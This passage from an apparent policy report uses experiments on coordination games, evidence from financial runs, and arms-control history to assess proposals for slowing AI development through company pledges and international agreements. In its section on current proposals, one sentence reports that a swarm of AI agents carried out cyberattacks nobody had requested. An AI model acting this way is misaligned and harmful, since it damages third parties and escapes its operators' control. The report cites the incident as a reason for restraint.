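In the median game mentioned earlier, from *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991), nine players each chose a number from 1 to 7, and earned more when the median was high and when their own number was close to it. In every session, the first-round median lasted through all ten rounds. The players settled on neither the best equilibrium nor the safest one, and van Huyck and colleagues concluded that "the historical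 accident of the initial median" had determined the outcome.

The payoffs, which Devetag and Ortmann reprint, made it hard to leave a mediocre equilibrium. Each player earned $1.00 if all nine chose 4, and $1.30 if all nine chose 7. A player who switched alone from 4 to 7 earned only $0.55, because the other eight kept the median at 4. Two other teams later got the same result with the same payoffs.

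People also carry expectations from one partner to the next. In *Playing safe in coordination games*, Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues (2003) found that the history players had observed influenced their choices both when they kept the same partner and when they were randomly given a new one after each game. A government may therefore be warier of one treaty partner after a bad experience with another.

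### Does failure cause failure, or reveal cautious players?

A median that never moves could reflect either past outcomes or the players' own dispositions, since the same people chose in every round. Nine cautious people would choose low numbers in the first round and again in the tenth, even if they forgot everything in between. To separate the two explanations, Al-Ubaydli, in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?* (2011), gave some groups a history they had not produced themselves.

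Students in groups of seven chose between a safe $3 and a risky option that paid $5 if most of the group chose it and $1 if not. After two rounds, Al-Ubaydli removed one student at random and split the other six into two groups of three for a final round. In other sessions, four of the seven players were computers. All four made the same randomly selected choice in both rounds, so they determined what the majority did. The three students then played the final round without the computers.

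| Outcome of the first two rounds | Groups of three that chose the risky option in round 3, if people had produced the outcome | If the computers had produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Most chose the risky option | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Most chose the safe option | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 |

A bad history reduced the success rate by 100 percentage points when people had produced it, but by only 30 points when it arose by chance. With so few groups, even the smaller effect is uncertain. Al-Ubaydli concludes that earlier experiments exaggerated the power of precedent, partly because people differ in their attitudes to risk. In a later test with lotteries, students who had started with the safe option were more risk-averse on average, which supports this explanation.

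Another explanation is that the two kinds of failure gave the students different information. In the all-human groups, a failure meant that at least four of the seven had freely chosen the safe option, so the students had good reason to expect the same choice again. In the groups with computers, the students knew that the computers had determined the outcome and that the other students had followed them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gap came from cautious players and how much from what players had reasonably learned about each other.

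If two governments raced in the past because neither could accept the risk of being the only one to restrain AI, a fresh start would not help much, and the agreement would have to reduce that risk. If they raced because of circumstances that have since changed, they may find a fresh start easier than their history suggests.

### Taking a precedent into a different game

Groups that have learned to cooperate in an easy game can often keep cooperating in a harder one. Devetag had 12 groups of seven play a critical-mass game, in which a number paid off only if enough people chose it, and then the weakest-link game. Seven of the 12 reached the best equilibrium in the weakest-link game, compared with none of the 11 groups that played that game first. Devetag randomly assigned students to the two orders, so the difference is unlikely to be due to some groups having bolder players.

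Of the first 12 groups, six of the seven that had reached the best outcome in the critical-mass game reached it again in the weakest-link game, while only one of the other five did. Practice alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because all 12 had already played 14 rounds of a similar game. Bolder members might account for some of it, as Al-Ubaydli's argument implies. However, only one group had all seven members choose the best number in the first round of the weakest-link game, and some groups that got there in later rounds slipped back.

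Failing at the weakest-link game seems to have hurt later coordination in only one of two versions of the critical-mass game. Five groups played the basic version after failing, and four of them reached the best equilibrium within five rounds. Six other groups went on from the weakest-link game to a version that paid more as more people chose the same number. Only one of them succeeded, compared with four of the six groups that played that version before the weakest-link game.

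Devetag suspects this had to do with what the players had grown used to earning. The weakest-link game had guaranteed them 7 points a round. In the basic critical-mass game, they could earn 7 points only if all seven chose the highest number, so settling for less would have felt like a loss. In the other version, they could each still earn 7 points by all choosing the lowest number. If governments behave like this, a group that has failed before may try harder once its old approach no longer brings the results it is used to.

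Precedents also seem to influence a new situation only if it visibly resembles the old one. Devetag cites an experiment by Marc Knez and Colin Camerer in which cooperation in a weakest-link game carried over to a prisoner's dilemma, but not when the experimenters numbered the options differently in the two games. Decades of nuclear inspections might therefore do little to help an AI agreement if officials regard the two as unrelated.

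### Growing a group from two members to twelve

Large groups nearly always fail at the weakest-link game. Weber used a precedent to solve this problem in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006). Two students played first, since pairs usually do well, and others joined, almost always one at a time, until there were 12. Each student earned $0.90 a round if all chose 7 and $0.30 if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 lost $0.30.

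In nine sessions, students waiting to join sat in the room and saw the group's lowest choice in every round, and everyone knew they saw it. In three others, they waited elsewhere and joined without knowing what had happened. Five control groups had 12 members from the start. The next table compares all the groups in their fourth round with 12 members, the last such round that every grown group reached.

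| How the group reached 12 members | Lowest choice in each session | Share of members choosing 7 |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% |
| Growth, with newcomers who knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% |
| Growth, with newcomers who did not | 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers kept a lowest choice of 7 until they reached 12 members, though one of them slipped to 4 soon afterwards. No control group had a lowest choice of 7 in any round. But coordination also often failed as groups grew. Three groups had already fallen to 1 when the twelfth member joined, and a fourth fell to 1 soon after. If each session counts as a single observation, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the first two rows about one time in ten.

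Weber explains the advantage with a model based on Crawford's. In the first round, the lowest choice is higher in a pair than in a large group, because there are fewer people to choose a low number. Newcomers who know the record then start close to it, and everyone's uncertainty keeps falling. If a newcomer doesn't know the record, every member becomes less certain, including the original ones. In each of the three sessions where newcomers didn't know the record, at least six of the ten chose a number below 7 in their first round.

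About 70% of the drops in the lowest choice came in rounds when someone joined the group. In one session, the lowest choice fell by 1 so regularly with each new member that several students began to lower their numbers in anticipation. Past enlargements can thus set a precedent for later ones. If a treaty's first new members caused trouble, the existing members might be nervous about admitting more.

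A fixed timetable may not be the best way to grow. In a related experiment, Weber let four participants act as managers and decide when to add people to their groups. All four added people too quickly at first, and the lowest choice fell. Two of them started again more slowly, and their groups reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

Groups can also grow without a manager. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports an experiment in which players could leave their group or merge it with another. In most communities, large groups with the best outcome came to prevail. They grew from small groups whose members trusted each other not to panic at an occasional dip, and people who had doubted them at first eventually changed their minds.

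Joining two established groups is riskier when their histories differ. Fehr, in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, merged such groups in a weakest-link game, and the merged groups failed to coordinate. If one bloc of countries had kept to its limits on AI and another had not, merging their agreements could harm the one that worked.

### Raising the reward, then lowering it again

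Weber's method does not help a large group that has already failed. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Brandts and Cooper tested whether changing the reward could help such groups recover. As in their 2004 experiment on what employees of an imaginary firm could see, the reward for raising the lowest effort in the group was low at first, and effort usually fell. When they increased the reward, coordination improved, and a small increase worked as well as a large one. Once players had settled on a higher effort, lowering the reward again had little effect.

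By contrast, coordination in the large groups in the 1990 weakest-link experiment collapsed again when effort stopped being free. This may be because the groups were so large, or because players who saw others choose 7 when it was free couldn't tell what they would do when it was costly. Brandts and Cooper changed the benefit and left effort costly, so players who worked harder were still taking a risk, and the others could learn something from seeing them take it.

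A temporary reward might therefore be enough to get governments out of a race. To reduce how confident each government must be that the other will restrain AI, the reward would have to depend on both doing so. A joint research fund could work this way if it paid out only while both complied.

Making it easier for parties to show what they are doing can also help. In an experiment reported in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game* (Masiliūnas, 2017), players chose an action and then decided whether to pay to disclose it to the rest of their group. Half of the groups escaped coordination failure when disclosure was cheap, and none did when it was expensive. Governments that had to reveal military secrets to prove that they had stopped would be closer to the groups for which disclosure was expensive.

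### Starting with two parties or with modest limits

On this evidence, an AI agreement is more likely to last if it begins with two parties and admits others one at a time, after a quiet period rather than on fixed dates. Newcomers should see the full inspection record, and existing members should know they have seen it. Even so, founders should expect attempts to add members to fail fairly often. A country waiting to join could also be racing to develop AI, whereas Weber's students did no harm while they waited.

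Modest limits could give the parties practice, as the critical-mass game did for Devetag's groups, but only if keeping to them requires giving something up. Suppose A is 60% sure that B would keep to a strict limit. If a government that would break the strict limit still keeps to a loose one nine times out of ten, B's compliance with the loose one raises A's confidence to only 62.5%. If such a government would keep to the loose limit only half the time, A's confidence rises to 75%, which is enough for A to restrain under the original payoffs. Compliance with a cap well above anything the companies plan to build would therefore be very weak evidence that B would keep to a strict limit.

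Whether a new agreement is likely to succeed after broken promises depends on why the parties broke them. Most of Al-Ubaydli's groups recovered from a failure caused by chance, but none recovered from one caused by their own members. A government might likewise forgive a violation by the other side's previous leaders, or one that both sides could trace to a misunderstanding. After deliberate cheating, another promise is unlikely to achieve much. The agreement would first have to change the payoffs, either by making it less dangerous for one party to show restraint alone or by rewarding both for complying. None of the experiments in this section involved promises, so they may understate the harm a betrayal does.

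### Whether there is time to grow slowly

AI may advance too quickly for an agreement to grow gradually. Weber's groups reached 12 members only in round 18 or 19 of 22. If each round were a quarterly inspection, building an agreement of that size would take more than four years. With monthly inspections it would take about a year and a half, and in Gan's example affordable monitoring stops deterring violations after about 19 months. But adding members too quickly can make coordination fail, as it did for some of Weber's managers.

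The objection is weaker against an agreement between two parties. In 11 of Weber's 12 growth sessions, the first pair had chosen 7 together at least twice in a row by the end of the fifth or sixth round. If the United States and China could keep advanced chips away from everybody else, they could build a record of cooperation with each other and add other countries to the agreement later.

Fast progress makes it harder to start with modest limits. As algorithms improve, a cap on computing power that seems safe when the parties sign could allow dangerous systems before the parties trust each other enough to lower it. They could avoid this by adopting a strict limit from the start, but each would then need high confidence in the other before either had complied with anything.

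## Evidence from firms, financial runs and treaties

Laboratory experimenters know whether a group that fails was playing a stag hunt because they set the payoffs, but nobody has a payoff table for a treaty or an airline.

Suppose two governments abandon a restraint agreement. They may have had the original stag hunt payoffs and lost confidence in each other. One may have come to value winning more, so that racing alone is now worth 5 to it instead of 3. Or one may have been racing in secret from the start. In each case, an outsider would see much the same thing, with both sides racing and blaming each other. The collapse was a coordination failure only if each government would have kept to the agreement had it been sure the other would. That is rarely on record, but it helps to know how much each could see, what it would have lost by restraining alone, and what finally changed its behaviour.

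### Investors who leave because others might

Mutual funds provide unusually good evidence, because investors who stay while others leave lose much more in some funds than in others. An investor who leaves a fund receives that day's closing price. The fund often sells assets to raise the money only afterwards, so the remaining investors bear the cost of selling. *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility* (Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, 2010) estimates that those who stay lose about 0.76% of their money in a month when others withdraw 37% of the fund. Withdrawals reach that level in about one month in a hundred. If the fund holds assets that are hard to sell, such as shares in small companies, the loss could be 1% or more.

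Investors who rush to withdraw money after bad results may all be reacting to the results rather than to fear of each other's withdrawals. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues studied 4,393 American share funds from 1995 to 2005. They compared funds whose assets are easy to sell with funds whose assets are harder to sell, where other people's withdrawals could hurt investors more. Among funds that were trailing the market, each further percentage point of monthly underperformance reduced the net flow of money by 0.27% of assets in the funds with easily sold assets and by 0.41% in the others, so investors in the latter were about 52% more sensitive to bad results.

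Chen and colleagues found no sign that bad results predict further bad results more strongly in funds with hard-to-sell assets. They also found no sign of this in closed-end funds, whose investors cannot withdraw money. The next table gives evidence against another possible explanation, that funds with hard-to-sell assets attract more alert investors. It shows how much more sensitive investors in these funds were to underperformance, in percentage points of assets for each point of underperformance.

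| Who owns most of the fund | Extra sensitivity, all investors | Extra sensitivity, large investors only |
|---|---|---|
| Small investors | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Large investors | 0.02 | −0.03 |

Large investors reacted more strongly to hard-to-sell assets only when most of the investors around them were small. The estimate of 0.34 is statistically weak, but the pattern is what we would expect if investors feared that others would withdraw. A large investor knows that its own money will stay, and the other investors can count on that too. This gives some support to agreements among a few large parties.

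The investors could not watch each other decide, and even the fund usually learned the day's total only the next day. The data also come mostly from calm periods, when few funds suffered anything like a run. They show that investors withdraw more after bad news when they fear that others will withdraw, but they do not show that this fear alone can cause a collapse.

### Airline workers and whale hunters

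In February 1995, Continental Airlines promised all 35,000 of its hourly workers a $65 bonus for each month in which it ranked among the five most punctual large American airlines. Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, found that the scheme raised performance. Economists would have expected it to fail, because a baggage handler who slacked off would hardly change the company's ranking and would still collect the money. An earlier version of the paper (2000) compared airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with airports where they weren't, which makes it harder to mistake improvements across the whole airline for effects of the bonus.

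Knez and Simester think the scheme worked because employees belonged to small, autonomous groups whose members monitored one another. People who work at the same gate can see who is slow and penalize them socially. But this explanation fits a prisoner's dilemma at least as well as a stag hunt, because a worker who expected everyone else to hurry could still gain by slacking unless colleagues penalized it. The case is therefore better evidence that people work harder when slacking is visible and quickly penalized than that workers overcame their doubts about each other.

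Punctuality rankings are also an imperfect measure of effort. As *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* explains, the government counted a flight as late only if it arrived at least 15 minutes behind schedule, and five airlines based staff bonuses on the resulting ranking. Workers at these airlines had a reason to rush a flight that was about to miss the cut-off and to neglect one that was certain to miss it.

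The whale hunters of Lamalera, a village on the Indonesian island of Lembata, come much closer to Rousseau's story. Michael Alvard and David Nolin made the comparison in "Rousseau's Whale Hunt?" (2002). The whalers' boats need crews of 8 to 14, and nobody can catch a sperm whale alone. In *Kinship, Lineage, and an Evolutionary Perspective on Cooperative Hunting Groups in Indonesia* (2003), Alvard recorded 853 hunts by 290 men over 80 hunting days in 1999. The men caught 131 large animals, which yielded about 4.4 kilograms of meat per man per day at sea. Men who hunted together got more food per head than men who fished alone.

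Under the village's rules, a man gains little by cheating. The main shares of the catch go only to the crews, craftsmen and boat-owning groups that took part, so a man who stays ashore forfeits his crew share. A man who turns up when others don't also loses little, because he can see who has come before the boat leaves and can often join another if his usual boat isn't going out. Everyone also knows in advance how the hunters will divide a whale into 14 major shares. Alvard thinks that without shared rules the hunt could collapse, because settling every claim would take too much effort.

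Most men sailed with members of their own lineage, a group that traces its descent through the male line. Knowing a man's lineage reduced the error in guessing his boat by about 60%, and lineage explained who sailed together better than blood relationship did. Alvard interprets shared lineage as a sign to each man that his crewmates will follow the same rules, although he didn't test whether it made the men more confident of this.

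Whaling in Lamalera is probably a real stag hunt, but the villagers solved it long ago. *Traditional Whaling Culture and Social Change in Lamalera, Indonesia* reports that the local way of life based on whale meat is 400 years old. A village that failed to solve the same problem would have no fleet for anthropologists to study, so we can't use this case to estimate how often groups fail.

### Two agreements that failed in plain sight

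The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume, but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. At the end of August 1961 it announced that it would resume testing, and it set off the first explosion on 1 September. More than 50 other tests followed that autumn, including the largest in history.

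Everyone could see the Soviet tests that broke the moratorium, but not the preparations for them. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists of his decision to resume testing on 10 July, seven weeks before the public heard of it. The long pause had also weakened the American ability to respond. The United States managed an underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, but needed almost eight months to start a new series in the atmosphere. In a televised address in March 1962, President Kennedy rejected another moratorium without inspections, arguing that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

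The Soviet decision to resume testing fits a prisoner's dilemma, or interests that had changed since 1958, better than it fits a coordination problem like the stag hunt. Moscow did cite French tests and Western hostility as its reasons, and Kennedy was under pressure at home to resume testing. But Khrushchev seems to have wanted the tests for their own sake, and an American promise to hold back would probably not have stopped him. When Sakharov told him that new tests would mainly help the Americans, Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union had to negotiate from strength, with the Berlin crisis then at its height.

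The withdrawals from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines also had an obvious cause. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland followed in April. All five gave formal notice that summer, and each withdrawal took effect six months later.

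These states feared Russia, which had never joined the treaty and was using mines in Ukraine. They did not suspect other members of hiding mines. They were already forgoing mines while the neighbour that mattered most to them was not. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply, and replacing them would take time, so if it waited for an invasion, it would have to face it without them.

The five withdrawals within months may not have been a chain reaction, because states facing the same threat, like the fund investors, can act alike without influencing each other. Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay, as did about 160 other members, so the fear did not spread through the treaty as a whole. The withdrawals show how an outsider can make an agreement unsafe for its neighbours, but not that members abandoned restraint because they doubted one another.

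### Inspections that expose the inspected

Inspections can expose secret preparation, but they also reveal information that would help the inspecting side in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is why states so seldom limit their weapons. Fear of cheating alone can't explain it, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by giving its rival enough access. A deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack or outcompete.

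In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors state B, which can try to arm in secret. For a deal to hold, B must expect to lose more from detection than it would gain from arming. The deal must also be worth more to A than exploiting what its inspectors have learned, and more to B than expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The paper's appendix shows that the main results survive when both sides can arm.

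An example with invented values shows how the two requirements can conflict. Peace without arming is worth 10 in total to two states, A and B. Without a deal, they have an arms race worth 5.5 to A and 2 to B. If B arms first, it gets 8. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success. Payoffs lose 10% of their value for each period of delay. A's spies alone would detect 10% of attempts, and inspections can raise that figure. Any military advantage that inspections give A is an equal loss to B.

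| A's military gain from each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B | Can they make a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 34% | 81% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 42% | 45% | Barely |
| 0.5 | 49% | 38% | No |

More intrusive inspections would help in the first two rows if the parties wanted a margin of safety, but would make matters worse in the last row. The minimum level of detection needed to deter B also increases from the top of the table to the bottom, because A has less reason to reward B's compliance once inspections have strengthened A's position.

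Coe and Vaynman claim that sufficient monitoring removes the need for trust. But their model, like Gan's, has an equilibrium in which states make no deal, and they assume that states will reach a deal whenever one would benefit both. A deal that passes both of their tests can therefore still fail because of doubt, especially if protecting military secrets limits inspectors to the minimum that deters cheating.

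Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that agency, because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so anything inspectors learned about his security could help a coup. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

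A government that wants to cheat can always cite military secrecy, so its objections to inspectors are usually weak evidence of its motives. Iraq's objections are stronger evidence because it had no weapons to hide. Some investigators thought that Saddam kept others unsure whether he had weapons in order to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this, pointing out that Iraq mostly obstructed visits to sites where inspectors could endanger the regime, and that recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing that danger. Neither explanation makes the war a simple stag hunt, because the United States wanted to remove Saddam as well as disarm him.

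Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could report on ships that took years to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which could quickly turn civilian recruits and aircraft factories to military use. Inspectors could have checked armies and air forces, but Britain feared that inspections would show both enemies and allies how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", partly because France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

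The same pattern helps explain what followed the test moratorium. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where rivals could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would require.

Diplomats can sometimes reduce the trade-off by limiting what inspectors can see. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty allowed intrusive inspections but protected key military sites. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

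Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that would report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to be competent, impartial and discreet. It could announce its verdict to all parties at once, making the verdict common knowledge while keeping the raw data secret. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that limits are especially hard to agree on when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and it is integrated into both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to see so much to detect a violation that they also learn many secrets.

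### Two nuclear treaties that outlived their inspections

The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 American and Soviet missiles by 1991. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001, so the United States had no treaty right to visit Russian factories when Russia began testing a new cruise missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, later said Russia had flown the missile beyond the 500-kilometre limit from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and a shorter distance from a mobile one. Together, he said, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied violating the treaty and made the same accusation against the United States. The treaty ended in August 2019, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

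If Coats was right, Russia cheated years before the United States threatened to leave. Both countries also had reasons other than mutual distrust to want the missiles back. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that Russia's neighbours were acquiring such weapons. In 2017, the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that the treaty would ban more than 90% of China's land-based missiles if China belonged to it. Better inspections might have settled the factual dispute sooner, but both countries would still have had reason to worry about China.

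New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, lasted longer without inspections than one might expect. Both countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that Russia then refused to let inspectors return and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped providing data but promised to respect the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors.

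Yet neither side rushed to build up its forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Restraint lasted nearly six years without on-site inspections, with at most a minor breach. Each side could still watch the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and could answer a build-up by putting stored warheads back on its missiles. Holding back alone for a few months was therefore not very dangerous, so neither side needed much confidence in the other.

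New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied formally. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that he called for a new and better treaty instead on the day it expired. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said that Moscow would observe the limits as long as Washington did, according to Particle.news' *New START Lapses as Russia Offers Conditional Compliance and U.S.–Russia Talks Resume*. In RFE/RL's *New START*, a senior State Department official denies that the two countries had even an informal understanding.

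A player in a stag hunt would make Lavrov's offer, but Russia would gain from American restraint whatever it planned to do itself. American officials gave a different reason for letting the treaty lapse. Briefly's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Last Cold War Treaty* reports that the under secretary for arms control called a deal with only one nuclear power inappropriate when the United States faced several. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that rivals may also each hold out for better terms, even when both would gain from a deal. The loss of inspections probably made renewal harder. But the evidence for a coordination failure is weak as long as one party says it no longer wants the old limits, even with full compliance.

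### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that these restrictions turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem.

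Suppose a country saves 2 by staying out and continuing to make the chemicals, but loses 0.1 in trade for every member. Joining is then better only if there are more than 20 members, so full membership and almost no membership are both equilibria. An entry threshold helped the drafters avoid the worse outcome. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the trade ban began with a large bloc of members. Barrett also considered the threat of a trade ban credible, because members that kept trading freely would have seen production move to countries outside the treaty.

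Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. Trade measures were one reason, and from 1990 richer members also paid poorer ones for the extra cost of complying. The United States hardly faced a dilemma. Barrett cites an official estimate from the time that cutting these chemicals would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $1,373 billion even if it acted alone. A country with payoffs like those doesn't need confidence that others will make cuts too, so the treaty's success is weak evidence of how governments behave when restraining alone is dangerous.

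That also helped the agreement survive cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Detection had taken years, but other countries did not restart their own production because they would have gained nothing from it. Emissions fell again after the discovery. A government that discovered a secret AI programme after several years could not safely be so patient.

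## How current AI restraint proposals measure up

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower progress within nine hours of one another. Amodei published an essay in the morning, Musk and Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis followed in the evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

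Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). However, this step requires little sacrifice.

Slowing down is a bigger sacrifice, and the companies have not agreed on what it means. Altman said progress should be slower than it otherwise could be. Outsiders can't check whether a company has done this, because they don't know how fast it could have gone. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Even at that pace, Anthropic could be moving more slowly than it might have. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what "pacing" means or how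 to implement it.

The White House has so far asked for less than the companies offered. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

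### Fourteen days alone, or ninety together

At the end of November, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he wants the law to impose on every leading company. The 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. The gap between the two figures roughly indicates how much restraint a company thinks it can exercise alone.

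Häggström (2026) wants AI development to stop altogether, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* he considers the offer tiny. He supposes that six more generations of models lie between today's systems and far more dangerous ones. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, although the true delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the older models.

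Amodei himself says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China before Chinese projects pull ahead. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. American companies could therefore observe the 14-day wait for six generations and probably stay in front. Observing the longer 90-day wait each time might use up the whole lead, unless China waited too.

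### Prospects with China, and the Manchester Compact

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but favors slowing it enough to keep it safe. The essay also welcomes a hotline that the United States and China have set up for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline does not limit development. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment in September, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the cooperation a slowdown would require was "highly unrealistic".

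Amodei ranks four possible deals with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, tests of models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full slowdown or pause. Governments could start with the easier deals as practice, but they would learn little about each other from the first, since a government that meant to race could easily keep a promise not to help terrorists. They would learn more about each other's intentions from the speed limit, but outsiders would find it much harder to check. For example, satellites couldn't detect that a laboratory had started using a new model for research three weeks early, because doing so requires no new building. Embedded evaluators might notice, if China and the United States each admitted evaluators whom the other trusted.

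Britain is aiming at a much larger group. According to "We need to draw a line in the sand" (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham will use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would not cap development, so a member that complied alone would lose little, and the number of members matters less than it would for a pause. Its most likely contribution to restraint is the disclosure of incidents, because if every government received the same report at the same time, each would know what the others knew.

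### Company promises that depend on rivals

Several companies' safety rules take their rivals' behavior into account. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that in that case it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act.

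OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed a similar adjustment once a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

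Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does may deter some cheating, because a company gains less from cutting corners if others will do the same. But they also let fear spread. A company that wrongly believes a rival has relaxed its safeguards may relax its own, which gives a third company a real reason to follow. OpenAI's conditions should slow this spread, because they require OpenAI to check what its rival has done before responding, and to respond publicly.

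Other promises do the opposite. A Lawfare article on coordinated pauses quotes a market-leading company that expects to slow or pause its own work if every other leading developer verifiably does the same. Its entry threshold is therefore participation by all the others. If a company has four such rivals and they decide independently, it must think each is 84% likely to pause for there to be an even chance that all four will. At 80% each, the chance is 41%. If all five companies made this promise, they could all keep racing without breaking it.

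OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a promise with no such threshold. The promise, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI's decision alone would end that part of the race. But OpenAI decides whether the other project qualifies, and a rival can hardly plan around a judgement that OpenAI has not yet made.

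*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also reports that people inside the laboratories worry about antitrust law, because regulators may treat an agreement between competitors to hold back a product as collusion. Amodei wants the government to grant waivers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with aligned commercial interests should not write the rules behind such a waiver. Altman has said OpenAI does not need to wait for a waiver before addressing safety. This legal uncertainty can also make companies doubt each other, since one that fears its rivals' lawyers will veto a joint pause has another reason to expect those rivals to keep going.

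### Five designs compared

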